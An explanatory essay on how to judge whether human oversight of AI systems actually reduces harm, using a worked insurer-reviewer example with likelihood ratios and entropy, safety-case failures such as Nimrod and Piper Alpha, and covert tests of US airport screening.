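# How to tell real oversight of AI systems from the feeling of control

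## What does it mean to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and step in when needed to reduce the harm it may do. For example, a radiologist checks the regions that software has marked on a head scan, a civil servant reviews the debts that a program has calculated for welfare recipients, and a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car. Organisations point to such people when someone asks whether a system is safe, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require oversight in high-risk uses. Overseers differ enormously in what they can see and change, and while some prevent a good deal of harm, others approve whatever the system produces.

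*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficiently low level. Deliberate means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd result is useful but is not overseeing the system. The job consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means watching what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening means acting on the results of monitoring, for example by correcting one output, halting the whole process or sending the system back to its developers for retraining. Neither part is worth much alone, because an overseer has to know when to intervene and be able to do it.

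Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, regardless of the effort put into it. An insurer may employ forty reviewers and still have ineffective oversight if its patients would have received the same wrong decisions without them. Any claim that oversight works therefore depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and we usually can't observe the latter.

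### A reviewer with 1,000 claims a week

Each week, an AI system might send a reviewer at a health insurer 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse a claim, 20 of which are wrong. These figures are invented, but KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a growing use of AI in handling claims.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the AI system is wrong, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. An override is the reviewer's decision to reject or change a recommendation. Some overrides are right and some are mistakes, so measuring the reviewer's performance takes two more numbers. The catch rate is the share of the 20 wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. A reviewer who overrides 15 of them has a catch rate of 75 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 980 correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. It applies to far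 more cases than the catch rate does, which will matter a great deal in the calculations that follow.

The insurer can count overrides from its own records, but it can't get the catch rate that way, because in practice nobody knows which 20 recommendations are wrong. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests both "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as measures of oversight. Override frequency is much easier to obtain but much less informative.

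Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for the reviewer, in rising order of difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the claims office, this happens when the system goes down, or when it flags a rare disease as beyond its competence and the reviewer decides the claim unaided. Even handover requires someone or something to notice the limit. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway, because its designers gave it no way to pass the case to a person.

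Error detection is harder because the reviewer gets no alert. The system is running normally and the wrong recommendation looks like the correct ones, so the reviewer has to notice the error unprompted. Success depends on whether the error is visible in the information the reviewer has, on the reviewer's skill, and on whether the available remedy works.

The most demanding goal is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires a reviewer who stops the wrong recommendations and leaves the right ones alone. Someone who catches most of the 20 mistakes but also reverses many sound decisions has succeeded at error detection, but may have made the insurer's decisions worse overall. Oversight can pass the basic test without achieving synergy. A reviewer who would make fewer mistakes alone than with the AI system may still be preventing harm that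 the system would have done on its own.

### Before, during and after

What overseers can prevent depends on when they step in. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect, as the claims reviewer does. This is in principle the strongest position, because a wrong refusal that the reviewer stops never reaches the patient. But *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that some organisations put a person there as a formality, in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgment. The paper calls the result a "veneer" of oversight over what is really automation.

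The phrase "before it takes effect" is also ambiguous. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may assess each case and release anyone the system wrongly identified, but by then those people have already been arrested.

A supervisor "on the loop" lets the system act but can stop it. Suppose the insurer's system pays and refuses claims by itself while someone watches a dashboard, ready to suspend it if refusals suddenly double. One person can cover far more cases this way, but individual mistakes get through. The supervisor also has to understand what is happening and have time to react. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection system as an example of automation that runs too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers have to build in the limits beforehand.

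Audit comes later still. An auditor examines the records of past decisions, finds mistakes, and may be able to reverse them, as banks sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction. The insurer can pay in March a claim it wrongly refused in January, but it cannot undo the effects on a patient who went without treatment in between. However, an auditor with a year of records can notice that the system refuses one group of patients more often than another, which a reviewer who sees one claim at a time may miss. The sample has to allow for such comparisons. The EDPS gives 10 percent of the logs as an example of a sampling rate and wants the sample to include different types of outcome, since an auditor who examines only refusals will never find a claim that the insurer should not have paid.

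Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, and use "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. Gaube and colleagues call all of these oversight. The wider usage is more convenient, but the narrower one reflects a real difference, because audit alone can prevent only later harms, not the one being examined.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

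In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective at preventing harm if and only if that person has causal power, access to the relevant facts (which they call epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An arrangement can fail any of these conditions and still look like oversight from the outside.

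Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The plainest failure is a stop button with no working connection to the machine. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and they also count cases where a workplace routinely ignores the overseer's decisions. A committee can be a pseudo-option too. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Advisers in Poland's job centres had more causal power. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade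 overrides.

Access to the relevant facts means knowing enough about the case, the system and the available remedies to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. The best-known example of reviewers lacking this access comes from the American insurer Cigna. The news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that the company's doctors could refuse claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. Cigna (2023) replied that the process uses simple software to match billing codes, with no AI involved, and that it applies only after patients have had their treatment. That reply concerns the type of software and how much harm it could do, but a doctor who has not opened the file still cannot notice anything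 that only the file would reveal.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Their example is watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind will wander. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Choosing to watch the show was arguably a failure of intention as much as of self-control, but the EDPS recounts that American accident investigators also faulted Uber because the company's design did too little to keep the driver attentive.

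The remaining condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Ordinary incentives are more likely than malice to cause this kind of failure. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees passed the notices on without a proper review. According to the EDPS, these employees had the theoretical power to override the system and understood enough to do so. A claims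 reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a similar incentive.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an organisation cannot create that responsibility simply by appointing someone. A reviewer who cannot see the file is not morally responsible for errors visible only in the file, though they may well be blamed for them. Gaube and colleagues describe cases in which overseers become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

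The four conditions are better at ruling out an arrangement as effective oversight than at confirming that it is effective. They come from conceptual argument, not from data on reviewers, and their proposers treat effectiveness as a matter of degree without saying how much is enough. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a disconnected stop button won't work. It is harder to confirm that an overseer has "sufficient" knowledge, meaning enough to do the job. We can hardly tell whether a claims reviewer has enough without measuring how many of the 20 mistakes the reviewer catches.

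### Harm, uncertainty and confidence

An oversight mechanism may reduce harm. It may also reduce uncertainty about outcomes by helping people predict what the system will do or estimate more precisely how often it goes wrong. And it may raise people's confidence, which this report calls reassurance whether or not the facts support it. People who talk about safety often treat these effects as one, but each can occur without the other two.

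Suppose the claims reviewer stops 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations every week, but the insurer keeps no record of this and tells nobody. Patients are better off, but the managers learn nothing about how often the system errs, and the public feels no safer because it has never heard of the reviewer.

Suppose an auditor replaces the reviewer, rechecks a large random sample of last year's decisions, and finds that about 2 percent were wrong. Before the audit, the managers had no idea whether the error rate was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Now they know, and if anything they are less confident than before. But if they file the report and change nothing, next year's patients will suffer as many mistakes as last year's did.

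Finally, suppose the insurer hires a reviewer who approves all 1,000 recommendations unread, and announces that a medical professional checks every decision. All 20 mistakes go through and nobody learns anything about the system, but confidence in it still rises. Safety researchers described this pattern well before the current wave of AI. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance, and find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, which may or may not help prevent injury. A related idea is security theater,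 which refers to measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them.

A human-in-the-loop claim is the statement that a system is acceptably safe or fair because a person reviews it. Such a claim encourages confidence in the system, but Manheim and Homewood hold that the person's presence alone does not show meaningful supervision, and that whoever makes the claim must justify why the arrangement is sufficient for the risk. Unfounded confidence can do harm. The EDPS notes that organisations may neglect thorough testing because they assume that human checks will catch any errors, and that the people affected may assume the same. If a patient and an insurer both believe that a doctor has studied the insurance claim, the patient has less reason to appeal against the refusal and the insurer has less reason to look for the 20 mistakes.

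## When is a check evidence that things will go well?

A doctor's approval of an insurer's decision is a good reason for confidence only if the doctor would probably have objected to a bad decision. The same is true of audits, inspections and laboratory tests. Passing one supports a claim only if a pass would have been unlikely had the claim been false. *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) gives the example of a maths exam that awards full credit to anyone who writes their name on the front. Full marks on this exam are no reason to think a student is good at maths, because a student who was bad at maths would have got them too.

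"Probably" is a rough threshold. A check that would have failed one time in five still provides a little support, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule relates what we should believe after seeing a result to what we believed before. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | true) is the probability that the check passes if the claim is true. There are two ways to calculate the probability that the claim is true and the check passes, and they must agree:

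P(pass) × P(true | pass) = P(true) × P(pass | true)

The same goes for the probability that the claim is false and the check passes anyway:

P(pass) × P(false | pass) = P(false) × P(pass | false)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels P(pass) and leaves Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

P(true | pass) / P(false | pass) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)]

After a pass, the odds that the claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(pass | true) / P(pass | false). This ratio is how many times more likely a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the exam that rewards a name, the ratio is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds. If a sound system always passes some test and a dangerous one passes it one time in 100, the ratio is 100, and a pass turns even odds that the system is sound into odds of 100 to 1.

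The probative value of a result is how much it should change what we believe. When a system passes a check, this is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a good system would pass divided by the probability that a bad one would. People who defend a check often point out that good systems pass it, which addresses only the first probability. Estimating the second requires some knowledge of how bad systems perform, which is usually harder to get.

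If passing a check is evidence for a claim, failing it must be evidence against the claim, because a check that is more likely to pass when the claim is true is also more likely to fail when it is false. A manager who would explain away any objection from a reviewer therefore has no reason to be reassured by the reviewer's approval.

### A nominal reviewer and an effective one

In the earlier insurer example, the AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 980 are correct and 20 are wrong. Before anyone looks at a recommendation, the odds that it is correct are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1.

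Suppose a nominal reviewer, who barely reads the files, catches 2 percent of the wrong recommendations and stops 0.5 percent of the correct ones. An effective reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and stops 5 percent of the correct ones. The fractions in the table are weekly averages.

| | No reviewer | Nominal reviewer | Effective reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 0 | 0.4 | 16 |
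| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 19.6 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations stopped | 0 | 4.9 | 49 |
| Correct recommendations approved | 980 | 975.1 | 931 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 1.97% | 0.43% |

The nominal reviewer approves 99.5 percent of correct recommendations and 98 percent of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015. The odds that an approved recommendation is correct rise only from 49 to 1 to just under 50 to 1. For the effective reviewer, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, and the odds rise to about 233 to 1. With either reviewer, the insurer can announce that a person approves every decision, but that announcement is substantial evidence that the decisions are correct only if the reviewer is effective.

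A high catch rate is not enough by itself. A reviewer who decided each file by coin toss would catch half of the mistakes, which sounds far better than 2 percent. But the reviewer would also reject half of the correct recommendations, so the likelihood ratio of an approval would be exactly 1, and 2 percent of the approved recommendations would still be wrong. Psychologists study this kind of task with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong and the readiness to object.

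The effective reviewer also stops 49 correct recommendations each week. How much this matters depends on what happens to them. If the insurer sends every stopped case to a second doctor who decides it correctly, the drawback is 65 extra examinations and some delay. But if an override turns "pay" into "refuse" and vice versa, the insurer ends up with 53 wrong decisions, 4 that the reviewer missed and 49 that the reviewer created, compared with 20 without a reviewer. With a catch rate of 80 percent, a reviewer whose overrides are final does more harm than good if they reverse more than 16 correct recommendations, or about 1.6 percent of them. This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly refusing a treatment is much worse than wrongly paying for one, an insurer may sensibly accept many false alarms about refusals.

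### How much does the insurer learn?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used entropy to measure uncertainty. For a recommendation that has probability p of being wrong, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can have. If p is 0 or 1, the answer is already known and the entropy is 0. At the insurer's base rate of 2 percent, the entropy is only about 0.141 bits, because anyone who guesses "correct" every time will seldom be wrong.

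The information gained from a review is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. The effective reviewer approves 93.5 percent of the recommendations. Each approved recommendation has a 0.43 percent chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.040 bits of entropy. The reviewer overrides the other 6.5 percent, which have 0.805 bits each. The weighted average is 0.090 bits, so the insurer gains about 0.05 bits per case. With the nominal reviewer, the insurer gains only about 0.0004 bits, less than a hundredth as much.

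A real check can raise uncertainty, which is why the figure after an override is 0.805 bits, compared with 0.141 bits before the review. Before the review, the insurer could be 98 percent sure that any given recommendation was correct. Of the 65 recommendations that the effective reviewer overrides each week, 16 are actually wrong, or about 25 percent. After an override, the insurer can therefore be only about 75 percent sure that the recommendation was correct, and someone needs to take a closer look. Information never increases entropy on average, but it often does when a check has found something.

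This makes the better reviewer look worse to a manager who wants peace of mind. The nominal reviewer raises about five objections a week, while the effective reviewer raises 65, most of them mistaken. A manager who doesn't know the catch rates could easily conclude that the nominal reviewer is overseeing a more reliable system.

Entropy also doesn't account for the stakes. A bit of information about a claim for glasses counts the same as a bit about a claim for cancer treatment, so entropy can't replace an estimate of harm.

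### Severity

The calculations so far rely on a known base rate. For a new system, the base rate may not be known, and people who disagree about the system will start from different odds. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a standard that doesn't require prior odds. Under its weak form, we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement between the data and the claim, Mayo calls that agreement "bad evidence, no test".

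Under the stronger form, we have evidence for a claim when it has passed a severe test. This means that the result fits the claim, and that the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Gardiner and Zaharatos give the example of Ronda, a wrestler who returns from a month abroad hoping she has gained less than five pounds. Her jeans still fit, but they might well fit even if she had gained more, for instance in muscle. Stepping on a scale is a much more severe test. Using a second scale makes it more severe still, because both would have to be wrong in the same direction to mislead her.

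Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test and its result. In another of Gardiner and Zaharatos's examples, a manufacturer compares 30 refrigerators that have a modified motor with 30 that don't, and finds a statistically significant difference in energy consumption. But the modification pays for itself only if it saves at least half a kilowatt. For the claim that it saves that much, the same data give a severity of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The manufacturer therefore has good evidence that the modification saves some energy, but almost none that it saves enough to pay for itself.

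Human-in-the-loop claims can mislead in the same way. A reviewer who compares the billing codes on a form may severely test whether the codes match but hardly test whether the patient needs the treatment. If the insurer says only that a doctor reviewed the decision, patients will assume that the doctor considered their medical need.

An old objection to severity is that it neglects base rates, and the effective reviewer is an example. Suppose the reviewer has overridden a recommendation, and consider the claim that the recommendation was wrong. Had it been correct, there was only a 5 percent chance of an override, so the claim has passed a fairly severe test. Yet three out of four such claims are false, because correct recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. Mayo's answer is that severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. This is consistent,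 but an insurer deciding what to do with its 65 overrides needs the probability. Gardiner and Zaharatos mention a compromise by Colling and Szűcs, who would use Mayo's approach where reasonable prior probabilities are hard to obtain and Bayesian methods for tasks such as weighing rival quantitative models. This seems right for oversight. An insurer with a good estimate of its base rate should use it, and a company launching a new kind of system should at least ask whether its tests would have found the faults it worries about.

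### Sensitivity

Philosophers who study knowledge have proposed a similar condition. They call a belief sensitive if the person holding it would not believe it if it were false. (Statisticians use the same word for a test's catch rate.) Gardiner and Zaharatos consider Mayo's severity an advanced version of this idea. In Error Statistics' *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023), Mayo calls their paper illuminating but sees "high hurdles" between the two fields.

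Sensitivity helps explain why a high probability is sometimes not enough. Suppose 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard and one refuses to take part. Prosecutors pick out one prisoner, Ryan, and argue that he is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Most people feel that a court should not convict him on this basis. The evidence would be exactly the same if Ryan were the one who refused. A claims reviewer who approves a recommendation because the system is usually right has the same problem. The reviewer will be right 98 percent of the time but would also have approved each of the 20 mistakes.

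The usual objection is that sensitivity demands too much. Ronda might check her scale by weighing a dumbbell on it. The scale could still be accurate for every object except Ronda. If so, she would get the same readings and still believe that her scale worked, so her belief that the scale has no such quirk is insensitive. Yet it would be absurd for her to worry about this possibility.

Gardiner and Zaharatos reply that sensitivity describes what it takes to rule out a possibility, and that a separate condition should determine which possibilities need ruling out. They use the condition epistemologists call safety, which a belief meets if it could not easily have been false. Ronda could easily be wrong because her scale is broken, so she should check for that, but she can ignore the possibility that the scale holds a grudge against her. Separating the two conditions is sensible, but it leaves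 open which failures could easily happen. Everybody agrees about bathroom scales, but experts may disagree about a new AI system, and the company that wants to sell it has an incentive to call the awkward possibilities remote.

The same reasoning explains when a second opinion is worth having. Gardiner and Zaharatos argue that corroborating evidence is powerful because it rules out possibilities that earlier evidence left open. Suppose the insurer adds a second effective reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. The likelihood ratios multiply to about 22.6, and the share of wrong recommendations among those that both reviewers approve drops to 0.09 percent, though together they will stop about 96 correct ones. If instead both reviewers read the same misleading summary of the patient's file, they may miss the same four mistakes, in which case the second review adds no protection,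 however thorough it looks.

### Probative blindness

In Bayesian terms, the probative blindness that Rae and Alexander describe is a larger rise in confidence than the likelihood ratio justifies. It can happen without dishonesty, and even when the system is safe. Two disasters show how it can happen to organisations that were making a real effort to be safe.

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the fire started when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. In the years before the accident, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument,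 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A good one should have identified the danger of a hot pipe close to a possible fuel leak.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the Haddon-Cave review called the work on the Nimrod's safety case "archaeological". The team gathered design data and other historical documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh, because it saw its task as showing that the Nimrod was safe rather than looking for gaps. The review also found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open when it handed over its work. A team working like this would have produced much the same file whether or not the aircraft had a dangerous pipe, so the likelihood ratio of the finished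 safety case was close to 1, despite years of effort.

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had a different kind of check. Maintenance crews had to get a written permit before taking equipment apart, so that nobody would switch it on in the meantime. On 6 July 1988 a crew removed a safety valve from a pump and sealed the opening with a metal disc. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, found that workers had routinely departed from the permit procedure, and that senior managers had been too easily satisfied with it because they heard of no problems. But workers who take shortcuts don't usually report them to head office, so the managers would have heard of no problems whether or not the procedure was working.

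The Nimrod team asked the wrong question. According to the essay *Ideological Bayesians*, updating by Bayes' rule is unbiased if people use all of their evidence, but people can only attend to some questions, and a link between what they see and which questions they ask can bias them in a predictable direction. Someone who asks only "What shows that this aircraft is safe?" may weigh each document correctly and still end up far too confident. On Piper Alpha, by contrast, the managers had no reliable way to hear bad news. Audits are supposed to provide one, but they don't always succeed. In a post for the trade magazine *Safeguard*, Bateman summarises research by Ben Hutchinson which found that safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals of a coming disaster and worked more as a source of comfort.

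Elaborate methods can add to the problem. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that consulting experts, combining several opinions, and using formal techniques to elicit them all raise safety analysts' subjective confidence in an analysis. These methods don't necessarily make the analysis more accurate. For example, if ten experts have all read the same incomplete file, their combined opinion will share its omissions.

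In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a similar danger in how AI companies argue that their most capable models are safe. They criticise safety cases that call a model safe because its developer could not find problems when it came to deployment. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn that without evidence from the whole life of the system, safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. They acknowledge that the evaluation methods in this literature are rigorous and that its writers don't intend to rubber-stamp anything.

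A search that finds no problem can still be excellent evidence, whatever the stage of development, if it would have found a dangerous flaw 99 times out of 100. The criticism by Feakins and colleagues is most serious where developers don't know how often their tests would miss a dangerous model. Nobody can then work out the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, so evidence about how the developers built the model becomes more valuable.

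### Why a clean record says little about rare failures

Human Factors 101 reports another remark from the Nimrod review, that an analysis of past incidents alone could have classed Challenger and Piper Alpha as safe the day before each disaster. NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

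The 24 successes did very little to settle who was right. A clean record was almost certain if the managers were right, and about 79 percent likely (0.99 to the power of 24) if the engineers were. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.27 in the managers' favour, although their estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower. Anyone who had good engineering reasons to believe the higher estimate should hardly have changed their mind.

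As a rule of thumb, n independent cases without a failure make failure rates above roughly 3/n implausible, because a system with such a rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing that record. To show in this way that a catastrophic error happens less than once in a million cases, the insurer would need 3 million clean cases. At 1,000 cases a week, that would take almost 58 years, during which neither the system nor the kind of claims it handles could change.

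Even a long record can mislead if people compiled it badly. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes how random tests can justify a claim about a system's probability of failure if they follow the "operational profile", the mix of cases the system will meet in use. It adds that a sceptical colleague should ask whether the testers ran the tests properly and whether the "test oracle", which decides if an output is right, was correct. At the insurer, the oracle may be the reviewer, and then a bad reviewer will make the system look good. The nominal reviewer catches about 21 mistakes a year (0.4 a week), while the system makes 1,040. The insurer could better estimate the true number by planting known mistakes among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

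Where a single failure would be irreversible, waiting for the track record to improve is also dangerous. Heino et al. (2024) define a false sense of safety as feeling safe while neglecting the possibility of ruin, meaning a loss from which recovery is impossible. Learning from experience works well for mistakes that an insurer can repeat and correct, such as small overpayments, but badly when the most informative event is the disaster itself.

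### Checks that work by deterrence

A check that yields little information may still prevent a lot of harm. The coin-tossing reviewer, a crude example, blocks ten wrong recommendations a week, even though that reviewer's approval is no evidence that a recommendation is right. Deterrence is a more useful example.

Suppose clinics exaggerate 50 of the 1,000 claims they send to an insurer each week. The insurer announces that it will investigate 20 random claims a week and stop doing business with any clinic it catches. The clinics get scared and stop exaggerating, so the investigators find nothing. One clean week is weak evidence that they have stopped, because a random sample of 20 would contain no exaggerated claims about 36 percent of the time even if 5 percent of all claims were still exaggerated. After a year of clean samples, the insurer can be confident that exaggeration is rare, but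 it still won't know why. The clinics may be afraid of the investigators, or they may have become honest for other reasons. To find out, the insurer would have to compare them with clinics that face no investigations.

A check can deter people even if it doesn't work, as long as they believe it does. Drivers may slow down for an empty speed camera until they learn that it's empty. A check with a low likelihood ratio may therefore still be useful, but an organisation that relies on deterrence should be able to say whose behaviour it expects to change. Random investigations can deter a clinic, and they might make a software supplier more careful. They won't deter the insurer's own AI system, which will keep making 20 mistakes a week until somebody corrects it.

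## Why do measures that change nothing still reassure people?

People often trust a check without knowing whether it works. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the term "security theater" in 2003, says this is partly because we use the word "security" for both a feeling and a fact. Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people mostly go by the feeling when they decide how to protect themselves. Governments and companies can satisfy them by making them safer and hoping they notice. They can also make people feel safer without protecting them, and hope the lack of protection goes unnoticed.

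In his view, the feeling tends to match the reality when people have seen enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion, and when emotion doesn't cloud their judgment too much. Burglar alarms meet both conditions well. Burglaries are common, so people can soon tell from the crime figures if an alarm is useless. A national antiterrorism system is much harder to judge. If there were no attacks before the government introduced it and none afterwards, nobody can tell from the record whether it worked.

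Human oversight of AI often resembles the antiterrorism system more than the burglar alarm. In the insurer example, a patient sees one decision and usually can't tell whether it is one of the week's 20 mistakes. The managers have records of all 1,000 decisions, but they hear only about the mistakes that the reviewer catches or a patient appeals. And a patient who has just been denied coverage for an operation is unlikely to assess the review process calmly.

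### Covert tests of airport screening

The most famous alleged example of security theater is the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) passenger screening at American airports. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that travellers can't learn from experience whether the screening works. Covert tests provide some of the missing evidence. Testers pose as passengers, carry mock explosives or banned weapons, and record how often they get through.

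Airport screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, an ABC News report by Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015). In one test, a tester set off the metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Overall, screeners caught about 4 percent of the testers. Seventy tests is a small sample, but the true catch rate for tests of this kind was probably no higher than about 12 percent.

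A catch rate of 4 percent makes a passenger's clearance almost worthless as evidence that the passenger is harmless. Even if the screeners never stopped anyone harmless, a harmless passenger would be only 70 / 67, or about 1.04, times as likely to get through as someone hiding a dangerous item. This applies only to people who hide things as well as the testers did. Screening does catch something, since the TSA counted 6,678 guns at its checkpoints in 2024, many of them presumably in the bags of people who had forgotten about them. But we can't work out the catch rate from that number, just as we can't from an insurer's count of overrides, because nobody knows how many guns got through.

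The figure of 67 out of 70 comes from unnamed officials briefed on a secret report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department. The inspector general's public testimony supports the general picture but doesn't confirm the number. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told a House committee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested, whereas ABC had written of failures at "dozens". He blamed technology and procedures as well as human error, and said his auditors had found some layers of security "simply missing".

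The TSA's standard reply to bad test results, that its testers were unusually skilled, doesn't work for the 2015 results, because Roth testified that those testers were auditors from his office with no special knowledge or training. The TSA's head, John Pistole, had told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own testers were like "super terrorists" who knew its protocols exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. If so, a low catch rate against them would be weak evidence of the catch rate against ordinary attackers.

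Screeners did somewhat better in later rounds of undercover tests, but still badly. When ABC News asked a source familiar with the classified results whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The official summary gives no rate but confirms weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG, 2017). In testimony to Congress two years later, DHS OIG (2019) still called the problems "persistent and troubling".

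The TSA also tests itself. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the TSA concluded in 2015 that one of its two covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably too high. The TSA then hired a contractor to check the tests independently. A manager who had seen only the earlier pass rates would have had what looked like a very good reason to be confident.

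The most recent dispute is over the rule that made airline passengers take off their shoes for screening, which followed a 2001 attempt to blow up an aircraft with explosives hidden in a shoe. DHS dropped the rule in July 2025, saying that better technology and several layers of security made it unnecessary. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026), citing CBS's reporting on classified findings, reports that inspectors then ran covert tests and found that the scanners could not effectively screen shoes. DHS disputes the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. If the inspectors are right, a rule that many travellers took for theater was making up for a real weakness in the scanners. People can misjudge a check in either direction, and an irritating one may still be useful.

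CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS allowed only 13 people to see a key finding, none of them TSA leaders. Kristi Noem, then the head of DHS, testified that the department had carried out all of the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Finding a weakness is of little use if the agency that has to fix it isn't told, even though there are good reasons to hide it from terrorists.

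### Does screening deter attackers?

Defenders of airport screening can reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which covert tests can't measure because the testers have nothing to fear from being caught.

This is plausible, but for a long time the TSA had no evidence of it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the agency had no data on whether any of its measures deterred attacks. These included the federal air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights and cost about $800 million a year. Deterrence is one of their main purposes. Officials said that it was hard to measure. GAO replied that agencies are supposed to assess whether their programmes work, and recommended that the TSA explore methods like those GAO and the White House's budget office had suggested. From 2018 to 2021 the TSA studied "threat shifting", or how attackers change their plans in response to the security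 they perceive, including how features such as a measure's visibility and predictability might influence them. GAO accepted this work as satisfying its recommendation, but GAO's public account doesn't estimate how many attacks any measure has deterred.

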